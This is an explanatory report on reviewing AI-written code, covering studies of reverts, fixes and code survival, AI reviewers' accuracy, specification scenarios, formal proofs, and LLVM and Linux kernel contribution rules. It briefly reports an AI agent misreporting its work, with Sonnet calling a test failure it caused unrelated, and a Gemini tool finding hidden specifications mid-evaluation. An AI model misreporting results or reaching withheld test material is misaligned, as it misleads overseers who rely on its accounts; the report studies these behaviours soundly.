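Shen and Tamkin's experiment doesn't show what happens to an experienced reviewer who works on code she knows well. It measured what people failed to learn in about half an hour, while Bainbridge worried about people losing existing skills over years. Some quiz questions asked people to find errors in code, but nobody reviewed a pull request. The quiz came minutes after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap lasts. A maintainer with ten years on a project might lose nothing by letting an agent write the next change, or she might slowly lose track of how the project works.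 Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because people don't have to think as much about what to ask.

Some developers say they have learned new skills by using AI. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described using AI for work that had been beyond their reach, with some reporting new skills. None of them took a test of what they had learned, but people may have some sense of how much they are learning. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the group without AI scored higher and also felt they had learned more.

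## What happens to AI-written code after it is accepted

If reviewers are letting more faults through, they should show up after the merge as reverts, bug fixes and rewrites. GitHub keeps a public record of most of these, so researchers can follow a change for months. Several teams have tracked changes by AI agents and by people this way, and they disagree about which need less correction.

### Reverts and security warnings

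In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) studied 37,623 pull requests opened between December 2024 and July 2025 to projects with more than 100 stars. Five coding agents opened 33,596 of them, and people opened the rest. Kraishan then followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days each.

| Author | Merged changes followed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
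| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | 3,035 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin had revert rates that differed from people's by more than chance would explain. The agents' combined revert rate was about 7.7%, well below people's, but that is because three quarters of the agents' changes came from Codex.

For each merged change, Kraishan took the file it altered most and searched the next 90 days of commits to that file for messages that read like reverts. This misses code that someone rewrote without such a message. It also seems to count reverts of other changes to the same file. If the shop's date function and currency converter were in the same file, and someone reverted a change to the converter, the date fix would count as reverted. So the revert rates may partly reflect how often people change the files.

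The projects differ too. Kraishan drew the human changes from 810 projects that also had changes from agents. Those projects contained 9,750 pull requests from agents, but the revert figure for Codex alone is based on 17,756. Thousands of Codex's changes therefore came from projects with no human changes in the sample, and developers on those projects may revert changes less often. The tasks also weren't assigned at random. If developers gave Codex small, clear jobs and Devin vague ones, the table could look like this even if the two agents were equally good.

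Kraishan also searched the added lines of 8,933 pull requests for text patterns that often signal a security weakness, such as a password written into the code. At least one appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. These figures include pull requests that projects refused as well as those they accepted. Claude Code had the highest rate, 9.5%, but its median pull request changed 495 lines, against 52 for people. Its pull requests therefore had far more text that could match a pattern. Per line, every agent's rate was close to people's.

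*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) used a different scanner and found worse results for agents in 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Agents' commits introduced 14% more security warnings per line of source code than people's, and the rate of severe warnings was 51% higher. Both studies count warnings, some of which will be false alarms.

### How long the code lasts

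The analytics firm GitClear gave an early warning about AI-written code after studying about 153 million lines changed from 2020 to 2023. The share of lines that people updated or reverted within two weeks rose as AI assistants spread. But GitClear measured all code together, so it couldn't show that AI-written lines caused the rise.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, tested whether agents' code is changed sooner than people's. They followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests until the end of 2025, and compared agents with people within the same 215 projects. Agents' lines did not change sooner, and when every pull request counted equally, they changed at 0.83 times the rate of people's lines.

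Other researchers have found the reverse. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) describes a study by Popescu and colleagues of about 110,000 pull requests, in which projects kept less of the agents' code and changed it more. It also cites Huang and colleagues, who found more redundant code in agents' changes and noticed that reviewers rarely complained about it. Redundant code causes problems later, when someone corrects one copy and misses the other.

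Whole projects may slow down as well. Xia and Miller cite a study of 807 projects that adopted Cursor. Development sped up for a while, but the code became more complex and stayed that way, and this eventually slowed the projects down.

### How one set of code can give several answers

In November 2026, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab reanalyzed their own data to find out why such studies disagree. Their paper, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, reports 88 analyses of the same merged code, each with a different set of defensible choices.

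The results for Devin depend heavily on those choices. A single pull request contained 41.7% of all the lines Devin added, and later commits changed only 4.8% of those lines. If every line counts once, that pull request dominates the result, and Devin's code changes at 0.90 times the rate of people's. The figure is 1.19 if every pull request counts once and 1.56 if every block of adjacent lines counts once. None of these figures is wrong, but a reader who saw only one could be too confident about whether Devin's code changes more or less often than people's.

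Lines of code also tend to change together. If someone reformats a file, 100 lines can change at once, and a method that treats them as 100 separate events will greatly overstate the certainty of its results. With that method, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed Devin's code changing sooner than people's. Once the researchers accounted for lines in the same project changing together, only 3 showed this, about as many as when they shuffled the labels at random.

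The result was steadier for agents that developers supervise more closely, mostly Copilot. In 42 of 44 estimates, their code lasted longer than people's.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab also applied approximate versions of five published methods to their data. Most of the differences found with the version of Popescu's method disappeared when they compared agents with people in the same projects, although Copilot's code still lasted longer. Kraishan's differences in later commits also disappeared. They did not repeat Kraishan's count of reverts.

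One of Kraishan's results looks doubtful even without a rerun of the analysis. Kraishan divided the number of later commits by the size of the original change, and by that measure Claude Code's changes needed about a tenth as much follow-up as people's. But Claude Code's changes were also nearly ten times as large, which would account for almost all of the gap.

The results also depend on when the pull requests were merged. In *Will It Survive?*, Devin's code lasted about as long as people's across all pull requests, but longer among those merged after mid-May 2025. Most of these studies use pull requests from before August 2025, and even Xia and Miller's end in May 2026. If an agent's underlying model has changed several times since a study, readers can infer little about the current product from results for an earlier version with the same name.

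### Whether it needs more repairs

Developers also edit code that has no faults. If a shop starts offering delivery dates, for example, someone will edit its date function even if the function works well. Bug fixes are better evidence of faults than edits in general, provided researchers can recognise them.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, checked most carefully whether merged changes were later corrected. For each merged change, they looked for a pull request within the next 30 days that was labelled a fix and edited one of the same files. Two people judged whether the second change corrected the first in a sample of these pairs, and an AI model judged the rest. A person then rechecked some of the pairs the model had classified as fixes and agreed with 90% of them.

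About 23% of agents' merged changes had a possible fix, but only 4.5% had one that checking confirmed. Counting every later fix to the same file would therefore exaggerate the problem about fivefold.

Over the period when both groups could be compared, 3.7% of agents' merged changes needed a confirmed fix, compared with 2.3% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a plausible range of 1.10 to 2.39. The difference is real, but it amounts to one or two extra fixes per hundred merges.

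In 70% of the confirmed fixes to agents' changes, the agent that made the original change also opened the fix. In *Revisiting the Survival*, people made 88% of the later commits that changed agents' code. These findings can both be true because most later commits aren't fixes. An agent that changes its own code may not be fixing it, either. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab examined 20 cases in which Devin changed its own lines, and in 14 it was continuing the original feature or a series of similar changes.

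Xia and Miller's results are consistent with Takerngsaksiri's. They found no clear difference in how often agents' and people's lines of code changed overall, but bug fixes and other corrections changed agents' lines at a 49% higher rate than people's. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

That finding depends on sorting commits by purpose, mostly from the words in their messages. When Rahman, Begoug and Shihab made a similar comparison on their data, sorting with simple keyword rules showed fewer corrections to agents' code than to people's, and sorting with AI models showed more. Neither difference was statistically significant. After they adjusted for the models' mistakes, about a quarter of later commits were corrections, whoever had written the code. Xia and Miller's sorting agreed much better with human labels than these keyword rules did,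 so the test doesn't refute their finding, but it shows that this kind of result can change with the sorting method.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people. They found later commits whose messages mentioned bugs and traced the repaired lines to whoever had last changed them. Agents introduced bugs about as often as people, or slightly less often. But in an earlier evaluation, only 39% of the commits that this tracing tool identified as the source of a bug were actually the source, so its errors could hide a modest difference in either direction.

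On balance, agents' code from 2025 probably needed somewhat more fixing than people's. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues have the most convincing measure, because they checked that each fix matched the fault. But their measure misses faults that nobody has found, and a fault like the shop's 3/4/2026 could go unnoticed for months.

### Extending code that someone wrote with AI

Agents' and people's code is hard to compare using GitHub's records because they get different tasks. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that avoided this problem by giving everyone the same task. Nearly all of its 151 participants were professional developers. In the first phase, some added a feature to a recipe website with an AI assistant and others did so without one. In the second, new developers each received one of those solutions at random and had to extend it without AI. If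 code written with AI is harder to maintain, the developers who received it should have more trouble extending it.

Developers who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, against 173 for those who inherited code written without AI, a difference that could easily be chance. The two groups' code scored 8.49 and 8.44 out of 10 on an automated measure of how easy it was to maintain. Tests covered a median of 70% of the code in both groups.

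The experiment was too small to rule out moderate harm. Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 people in the second phase but got usable solutions from 75. For code by habitual AI users, their estimate of the effect on the next developer's time ranged from 45% less to 32% more. About half of all participants also worked with interruptions, so many of the times are the participants' own estimates.

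How the first group used AI to write the code matters more here. Borg and colleagues ran the experiment in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and most participants used assistants that completed lines or answered questions. Some let the AI do nearly everything, but at least two used it only to learn the technology and then wrote all the new code by hand. The result is mildly reassuring about people who work through a problem with AI's help, but it provides little evidence about a pull request that an agent wrote alone and nobody read.

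### Failures of software that nobody read

The best-known failures of unreviewed software are hard to learn from. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026, and its founder said he hadn't written any of its code. Within days, researchers at the security company Wiz found that outsiders could read and alter its database, including about 1.5 million secret tokens that agents used to log in. The site had never set rules for who could see which records.

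A competent reviewer would probably have caught the open database, but an automated scan might have too, and people left databases open long before AI wrote code. The founder's remark shows that AI wrote the code, but not whether he read it.

Amazon's case is even weaker evidence. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company had responded to a run of outages by requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. If that is true, the outages do not show whether reviewing such code helps. Even if the report is right, it shows only that managers thought senior approval would help.

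### Reviewed and unreviewed code compared

All the studies of merged code above compare agents with people. Measuring the value of human review would require comparing AI-written changes that someone reviewed with similar AI-written changes that nobody reviewed. None of these studies does that, though some contain clues.

Xia and Miller estimated how much faster lines written by AI agents changed than lines written by people in each of 177 projects, then looked for project features that predicted the gap. The best predictor was the share of pull requests merged without review. When that share was 10 percentage points higher, agents' lines changed about 6% faster relative to people's.

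This is suggestive, but the gap includes every kind of later change, such as new features, and the share covers people's pull requests as well as agents'. A project that reviewed all of its agents' changes but none of its people's could still count as having little review. The effect was also barely statistically significant, and all six features together explained 6% of the variation between projects. Xia and Miller see a pattern in which weaker safeguards, including weak testing, go with more upkeep. Their own estimate for tests is in the opposite direction, though this could be chance.

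Comparing individual changes can be even more misleading. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that an agent's change with ten times as much review activity as another in the same project had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix later. Kraishan found review records for about 5% of Codex's pull requests and 51% of Copilot's, yet projects reverted Copilot's changes twice as often. Both results probably arise because difficult changes attract more review and also break more often, not because review makes code worse.

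In the average project that Agarwal and colleagues examined, 34.5% of agents' merged pull requests had no human review on record. But as Duma and colleagues warn, people sometimes read code without leaving a trace, so GitHub's records can't cleanly separate reviewed code from unreviewed code.

An experiment could test whether human review reduces faults in AI-written code. A company would let its agents submit changes as usual, run its automated tests, and then randomly choose which passing changes a person must review and which are merged without review. The choice has to come after submission, because developers might prepare a change more carefully if they know someone will read it. For the next six months or a year, engineers who didn't know which group a change belonged to would trace each fault to its source and judge how serious it was. The company would also record the hours reviewers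 spent and the changes they rejected.

Comparing reviewed and unreviewed changes wouldn't require an enormous sample. Suppose 4.5% of unreviewed changes need a fix within 30 days, the rate Takerngsaksiri and colleagues confirmed for agents, and review halves that rate. By a standard calculation, about 1,000 changes in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The invented team that produces 200 changes a week could supply them in ten weeks. The comparison would need more changes if review helped less, or if faults clustered in a few parts of the program.

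Choosing which changes to include is harder. No sensible company would merge unread changes to its payment system for an experiment, so the trial would probably be limited to code where mistakes do little harm. Even if review added little there, it could still be well worth the time for payment code.

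## How much of the review machines can do

Teams with more changes than they can read already leave some of the checking to machines. An AI model can read a change and comment on it, as a colleague would. A program can compare what the code does with a specification, a separate statement of what it must do. A machine can also check a mathematical proof about the code, and the proof covers inputs that nobody has tried.

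### AI reviewers and how often people take their advice

An AI reviewer receives a code change, often with access to the rest of the project, and returns comments. Many of these include replacement code that the change's author can accept directly. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) tracked such suggestions in 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. The projects adopted 16.6% of the suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people.

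But the AI reviewers made far more suggestions, 88,011 against 25,673. That works out to about 14,600 adopted suggestions from AI and 14,500 from people. Among suggestions about defects, the projects adopted roughly 5,500 from AI and 330 from people. The defect comparison is unfair to people, who offered replacement code in only a fifth of their conversations and may have described most defects in words. Still, AI reviewers clearly find plenty worth fixing, though code authors have to deal with six AI suggestions for each one they use.

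Some of the unused suggestions were useful too. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 suggestions that people had answered but not adopted. About 29% were wrong, but in another 24% the code's author fixed the problem differently, so the AI had correctly identified a problem.

More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments proposed an improvement or pointed out a defect. Human reviewers also asked what a change was for, and such questions made up 31% of their comments on human-written code. One asked why a change removed a dummy login credential. Such a question can reveal that the author misunderstood the task, which a suggested fix usually can't.

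People go through 11.8% more review rounds on average with agents' code, and some of the extra rounds are about the agent itself. In one case, an agent offered to move part of its work into a separate pull request. When the reviewer asked where that pull request was, the agent replied that it couldn't create pull requests.

### How many wrong changes they let through

Adoption rates don't show what AI reviewers miss. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested this by giving three Claude models 90 changes that agents had written for Django, a toolkit for building websites. The researchers judged 35 of the changes correct and 55 wrong. All the wrong ones had passed the original tests, and nearly all had failed a stricter set. The models could read the project, run the code and write their own tests, but couldn't see the stricter tests or use the internet.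 Each model reviewed every change at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

| Model and effort | Wrong changes accepted, of 55 | Correct changes rejected, of 35 | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 | 2 | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 26 | 2 | 9.5 cents |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 | 2 | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 | 3 | 4.7 cents |
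| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 | 4 | 0.8 cents |

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong changes. That is poor for a final check but good for a first check at this price. Suppose a project gets 1,000 changes that pass their tests and 167 are wrong, close to the share that the stricter tests found among agents' Django changes. Opus at high effort would reject about 91 of the wrong changes and about 48 good ones, for $120. People spending half an hour on each change would need 500 hours.

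Across all the settings, the reviewers accepted wrong changes 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews they had described the defect in their comments. Similarly, a reviewer of the shop's date fix might note that 3/4/2026 would become the 4th of March, then approve it because the customer had complained only about 25/12/2026. A maintainer who reads only the verdict would miss these warnings.

Some of the approvals may have been right. Shen and colleagues used an AI model to check the labels, and for 32 of the 55 changes labelled wrong, it judged that the original request didn't require what the stricter test checked for. It found a clear requirement in only six, and Opus at medium or high effort approved just one of those. Six cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but the 45% could be much too high. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that puts every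 change through an AI reviewer, so they had little reason to make AI reviewers look bad.

People could in principle catch the faults an AI reviewer misses, but its comments affect where they look. In 2024, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* reported an experiment in which 29 developers reviewed programs with planted faults. When they started from a review by GPT-4, they concentrated on the places it had pointed to, and found more of the minor faults but not more of the serious ones. GPT-4 is long out of date, but another finding doesn't depend on how good it was. Even when the researchers supplied a review that listed every planted fault, the developers saved no time, because they had to check each comment against the code.

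### When review makes the code worse

An AI reviewer can also do harm if another agent acts on its comments. *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), from the AI company Imbue, describes a chain of three agents in which one wrote a fix, another reviewed it and a third dealt with the comments. On average, the review and repairs did not significantly change how many tests the code passed.

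In one case, Claude Opus had correctly fixed how a web browser read colours. The reviewer reasonably asked for more tests. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet, added them but also rewrote the rounding, which broke an existing test. Sonnet reported the failure as unrelated to its changes and finished without fixing it.

Imbue also ran the chain on 15 changes that already passed every test. The reviewer commented on eight of them, usually to ask for tests, and one change ended up worse. Sonnet's edits averaged 46 lines when it received long explanations, compared with 19 for short summaries. Letting Sonnet skip problems it wasn't confident about prevented the worst damage.

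An experiment with two models that are now several versions old supports the same conclusion. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed each other's solutions to 116 programming puzzles, without running the code, and returned a final version of each. GPT-5.5 repaired three of Opus's solutions and broke 13, while Opus repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's and broke five.

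A reviewer that only comments can't break anything, but a person has to decide which comments to act on. That can be a lot of work when five out of six suggestions go unused.

### Whether an AI reviewer shares the author's blind spots

When AI reviews an agent's code, the reviewer is often the same product that wrote it. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million pull requests by agents and found an AI review on 248,641 of them. In 84% of those, the product that wrote the code also reviewed it. Three of the four products they could compare left more comments on their own work than on other products' work, so there is no sign that these products approve their own work without scrutiny. But the number of comments doesn't show whether they were right, or what the reviewer missed.

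Zietsman (2026) argues that AI review of AI-written code is circular. If nobody has written down what the code should do, the reviewer has only the code and its own training to go on, and the model that wrote the code learned much the same things in training. Two reviewers that each miss 20% of faults would together miss only 4% if their misses were unrelated, but 20% if they always missed the same faults.

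The Django experiment gives a rough measure of how much two models' misses overlap. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong changes, and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. Both accepted the same 21, compared with about 13 if their misses had been unrelated. Haiku still rejected 5 of the changes that Opus accepted. Both models are made by Anthropic, so similar training may explain some of the overlap, but some faults are hard for everyone and some of the labels may be too strict. Two human reviewers would probably share misses too.

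*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace human inspection, but concedes that agents writing and reviewing code may have the same blind spots if they come from one model family. Its main remedy for missed defects is to require several agents, based on different models, to all approve a change before it goes in. This would help, but it would also block more good changes. If each of four reviewers independently rejected 6% of good changes, as Opus did, together they would hold up more than a fifth of them.

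### Checking code against a specification

Zietsman would instead write down the intended behaviour first, as scenarios that a program can run. Each scenario gives a starting situation, an action and the required result. One for the online shop could be "Given a customer in London, when she types 3/4/2026, the site stores the 3rd of April." This is an automated test, but its author works from the shop's needs and doesn't have to see the code. StrongDM's hidden scenarios used a similar idea.

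Zietsman ran three small experiments, each using five Python functions with one planted bug per function. AI models reviewed every function five times without a specification. The first set had textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years, and Claude found all of them every time. This counts against the strongest form of the argument, since Claude was reviewing code that Claude had written. It suggests that an AI reviewer would also notice a well-known trap like the ambiguous date 3/4/2026, if it knew the shop had British customers.

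The later experiments used code with bugs that count as errors only under the rules of a particular trade. In the third experiment, four AI tools reviewed the functions. The table shows the number of reviews, out of five, in which each tool found the bug.

| What the function got wrong | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| When the trading day for gas begins | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
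| Which medical code can be the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| The cost of electricity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel function shows what a specification adds. The rule requires enough spare fuel for 30 minutes in a jet and 45 minutes in an aeroplane with piston engines, and the function had swapped the two. A piston aeroplane that burns 40 litres an hour needs 30 litres in reserve, but the function returns 20. A scenario that gives 30 as the right answer will fail, and whoever runs it doesn't need to know anything about aviation. Without the scenario, Claude said in all five reviews that the swapped figures were the official ones.

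Gemini's success shows that a different model can help. But no model noticed that the medical function wrongly allowed codes for the external cause of an injury to appear as the main diagnosis.

Scenarios caught every bug in all three experiments, but Zietsman had aimed them at bugs he already knew about. A real team has to think of the right scenario without knowing where the fault is. The reviewers also worked without the written rules, whereas an agent on a real project might look up the fuel rule. During one run, Gemini's tool found the specifications on the computer, and Zietsman had to repeat the run with access blocked.

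A reviewer can't look up a rule that somebody knows but nobody has written down. For example, the shop's London warehouse might type dates with the month first because its software came from an American office, and a reviewer couldn't learn that from any amount of training.

A plain sentence stating the rule may be enough to fix this. In the second experiment, the notes inside the functions originally stated the trade rules, and Claude compared the code with them, so Zietsman had to rewrite the notes to make the test work. But he also cites research by Jin and Chen in which models that compared code with written requirements often rejected correct code. A scenario, by contrast, gives the same result for the same behaviour every time.

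Checking code against a specification misses anything nobody wrote into the specification. It's also poor at catching faults that depend on timing, such as when two customers buy the last coat at the same moment. A program can also meet every scenario while its code becomes badly structured, and Zietsman thinks AI reviewers are most useful for such structural problems. If the specification itself is wrong, the check will approve code that does the wrong thing.

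AI can also write the scenarios. Zietsman cites a trial at BMW in which AI turned task descriptions into scenarios, and developers reported that this often saved a full day per feature. But an AI that misreads the task will repeat the mistake in the scenarios, so someone who knows what the shop needs has to read them. That person doesn't have to be a programmer, since a shop manager could easily correct the sentence about the customer in London.

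### Proving something about the code

A scenario covers one case, while a proof covers every case in a stated range. Take the shop's first, faulty date fix, and suppose someone wants to prove that it never stores an impossible date, such as the 31st of February. There are three possibilities:

1. The month-first reading is a real date, and the function stores it.
2. Only the day-first reading is a real date, and the function stores that.
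3. Neither is a real date, and the function stores nothing.

The proof is valid, so the function never stores an impossible date, whatever the customer types. But when a Londoner types 3/4/2026, meaning 3 April, the function still stores 4 March. To rule that out, someone would have to prove a different property, that the function always reads the first number as the day for British customers. The attempt would fail on 3/4/2026 and expose the bug.

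Proofs about real programs are too long to check by eye, so a small program called a proof checker goes through every step. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof, as they would have to trust an AI reviewer. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it and make the model try again. He would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

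Until recently, such proofs cost too much for almost everyone, as Smith (2026) notes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude changed that in a project with the verification company Theorem, proving security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use).

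The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it fails. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report on a Russian technology news site, the project automatically converted these tests into specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the program fail. The proofs came to about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Along the way, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. One bug, in a library that reads XML files, let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

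EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that each of 239 test programs will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs assume a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V chip. They don't strictly cover most laptops, which have other chips and run differently compiled versions of the same libraries.

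This result is very strong, but it covers a modest property, since the XML library could read a price of 100 as 10 every time and still exit normally. OpenNET also mentions a more demanding proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, follows the published standard for its format. That proof covers whether the output is correct, and it was possible because people had already written down what counts as correct output.

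Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a case where the AI supplied more of the specification. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Opus 5.5 turn the code of another Anthropic product into formal mathematics. He got 16 pull requests that fixed bugs from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but it doesn't establish whether the code is correct, because a proof covers only its own model and specification. An AI that derives the specification from the code might also copy the code's mistakes into it. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they gain if customers think specifications are hard, but the date example supports them.

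Keles (2026) has similar reservations in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, even though he is very optimistic about formal verification and thinks that AI has made it mainstream. Hearing that someone has formally verified a system doesn't make him much more confident in it, because people mean so many different things by "formally verified".

### Which decisions stay with people

People still have to catch the faults that AI reviewers miss, but only because the reviewers aren't good enough yet. Catching a fault like 3/4/2026 doesn't require a human, and a better model, or a second one from another company, will catch more faults. The same goes for judging which comments are correct.

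Deciding whether a defect matters is a different task from finding it. When an AI reviewer describes a fault and passes the change anyway, it may have misread the request, and better models should make that mistake less often. But the request may also not say whether the fault matters, which seems to have been true in many of the Django cases. Somebody then has to say what the project wants. An AI reviewer could at least ask, though the ones Zhong and colleagues studied rarely did.

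With a specification, machines can already run the scenarios, draft new ones and look up published rules. They can't discover what the shop wants if the shop hasn't decided. The shop could read British dates day first, or it could avoid the problem by replacing the text box with a calendar. An AI might well recommend the better option, but the choice still belongs to the shop, which will have to deal with the customers. If the owner tells an agent to choose for her, she has still decided to let it choose and has to answer for the result.

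Proofs leave people the least to check, because the proof checker determines whether the argument is valid. Machines can also help with the technical question of whether the mathematical model matches the real chip. But the choice of which property to prove depends on what people want from the software. That choice was easy for the 123 libraries, because practically everyone wants a program not to crash and volunteers had already written the fuzz tests. Most companies have nothing comparable for their own rules about refunds or delivery dates.

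The person responsible for the code might therefore read the specification and leave the code to machines. That could be a better use of their time than reading the code change, if the specification is short and covers what matters. It works less well for anything that nobody thought to specify, because someone or something still has to check the code for it, and for now even a good AI reviewer may miss a large share of the faults.

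## What software projects require of people who submit AI-written code

LLVM and the Linux kernel, two of the largest open-source projects, accept AI-written code only if the person submitting it has reviewed it. A contributor who read the specification but not the code would break this rule. Rules like these are the closest open-source projects have come to defining what someone must do before AI-written code counts as their own contribution.

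### LLVM's rule

LLVM is a collection of tools for building compilers, the programs that turn source code into instructions a processor can run. The project lets contributors use any tools they like, provided there is "a human in the loop". That person must read and review all AI-written code and text before asking anyone else to review it. If everyone followed this rule, a maintainer would never be the first person to look at a change, as one reviewer in Baltes and colleagues' study felt he was.

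Within the project, the contributor is "always the author" and fully accountable for the work. This does not determine who holds the copyright, which is a legal question.

Contributors must also be able to answer questions during review. LLVM discourages them from passing a maintainer's comments to an AI, because nobody learns from it, and advises newcomers to start with small changes that they fully understand. It also strongly recommends that people write the description of a change themselves, using tools for translation or copy-editing if needed.

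LLVM requires contributors to disclose when a change contains a substantial amount of AI output, for example by adding a line that starts with "Assisted-by:" to the commit message. The policy doesn't define "substantial". The disclosure is meant to help reviewers, and the project doesn't intend to track which parts of its code AI wrote.

LLVM also forbids using AI to fix problems labelled "good first issue". These are mostly simple, non-urgent problems that the project keeps so newcomers can get to know the code. An agent might fix one perfectly in a few minutes, but nobody would learn from it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers with an AI assistant learned less about an unfamiliar library, which suggests that this worry is reasonable.

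The rules cover design proposals, bug reports and review comments as well as code. They ban agents that act in the project's online spaces without a person's approval, including AI reviewers that post comments on their own.

### When a change costs more than it's worth

LLVM's policy explains its rules using the idea of an "extractive contribution", from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*. A contribution is extractive if reviewing and merging it takes more effort than the benefit to the project justifies. Under LLVM's "golden rule", the project should gain more from a change than its reviewers give up in time.

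Suppose a patch improves variable names in a part of LLVM that hardly anyone touches, and a maintainer would need two hours to check it. The maintainer could spend those two hours fixing a crash instead. The patch fails the test even though nothing is wrong with it, and it would also fail if someone had written it by hand.

If maintainers looked only at the code, the test would exclude many beginners too. A maintainer might spend an hour reviewing a newcomer's first fix that they could have written themselves in ten minutes. Projects used to accept that lost time because the newcomer might stay. According to LLVM, maintainers would often review anything people sent because it showed interest from a possible long-term contributor.

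AI has weakened that sign, as Lamb noticed at DataFusion. Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you…*, point out that the effort of preparing a change also kept the number of changes down, because many people gave up before submitting anything.

Contributors can pass the test by making a change more useful or easier to check. LLVM's example is a pull request with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a program still does the same thing after a compiler rewrites it. LLVM calls such a proof a strong signal of value and correctness.

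LLVM admits that nobody can weigh these factors objectively, and it leaves the decision to the maintainers. If a change seems to break the policy, the maintainer uses a standard reply to ask the contributor to justify it. Maintainers can also label the change "extractive" so that other reviewers know to spend their time elsewhere. If the contributor still doesn't improve the change, moderators can lock the conversation.

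### The Linux kernel's sign-off

Each change to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, carries a line that begins "Signed-off-by:" and gives a person's name and email address. This line, called the sign-off, refers to the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short text that the kernel's developers adopted in 2004.

A person who signs off a change certifies either that they created at least part of it and have the right to submit it under the project's licence, or that they are passing on other people's work under terms that allow it. They also accept that the record of their contribution will be public.

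The certificate deals with the right to submit code, so someone could truthfully sign it without having tested or even understood the code. The Linux kernel's guide to using AI, *AI Coding Assistants*, therefore also requires the submitter to review all AI-written code, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the change. An AI agent must never add a sign-off, because only people can legally make the certification.

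The OpenInfra Foundation, which hosts the cloud-computing software OpenStack, uses the same certificate. Under the foundation's policy, revised in September 2026, the sign-off covers the entire change, including any parts that AI generated. A contributor therefore can't sign for only the lines they wrote and leave the rest to the reviewer.

The certificate is harder to apply when the submitter only asked an agent for the code. It was designed for code that the signer wrote or got from someone else, and an agent's output doesn't fit neatly into either category. A person who typed a request may have created the code "in part", depending on what counts as creating it.

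The kernel's guide also gives instructions to the AI. When an assistant finds a nontrivial bug, it must try to write a program that triggers it, and stop if the bug isn't real. It must then write a fix, test it, discard it if it doesn't work, and state clearly what it could not test. It must not send anything to the maintainers itself. These steps produce evidence that a maintainer can check by running code, which is much easier than checking a person's assurance that they read the code.

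### Torvalds's objection and the short life of a tag

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads the kernel's development, didn't want rules that treated AI as special. In a January 2026 email in the thread *Documentation: Provide guidelines for tool-generated content*, Torvalds (2026) argued that people who submit AI slop won't label it, so documentation can't stop them. "The documentation is for good actors," he wrote. He wanted the documentation to call AI "just a tool" and to take neither side in the wider argument about AI.

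A disclosure rule doesn't filter out people who ignore it, as Stenberg found at curl, but written rules can still help. An honest newcomer may not know that maintainers expect them to read an agent's code before submitting it, and a written rule lets a maintainer refuse an unread change without arguing about it each time.

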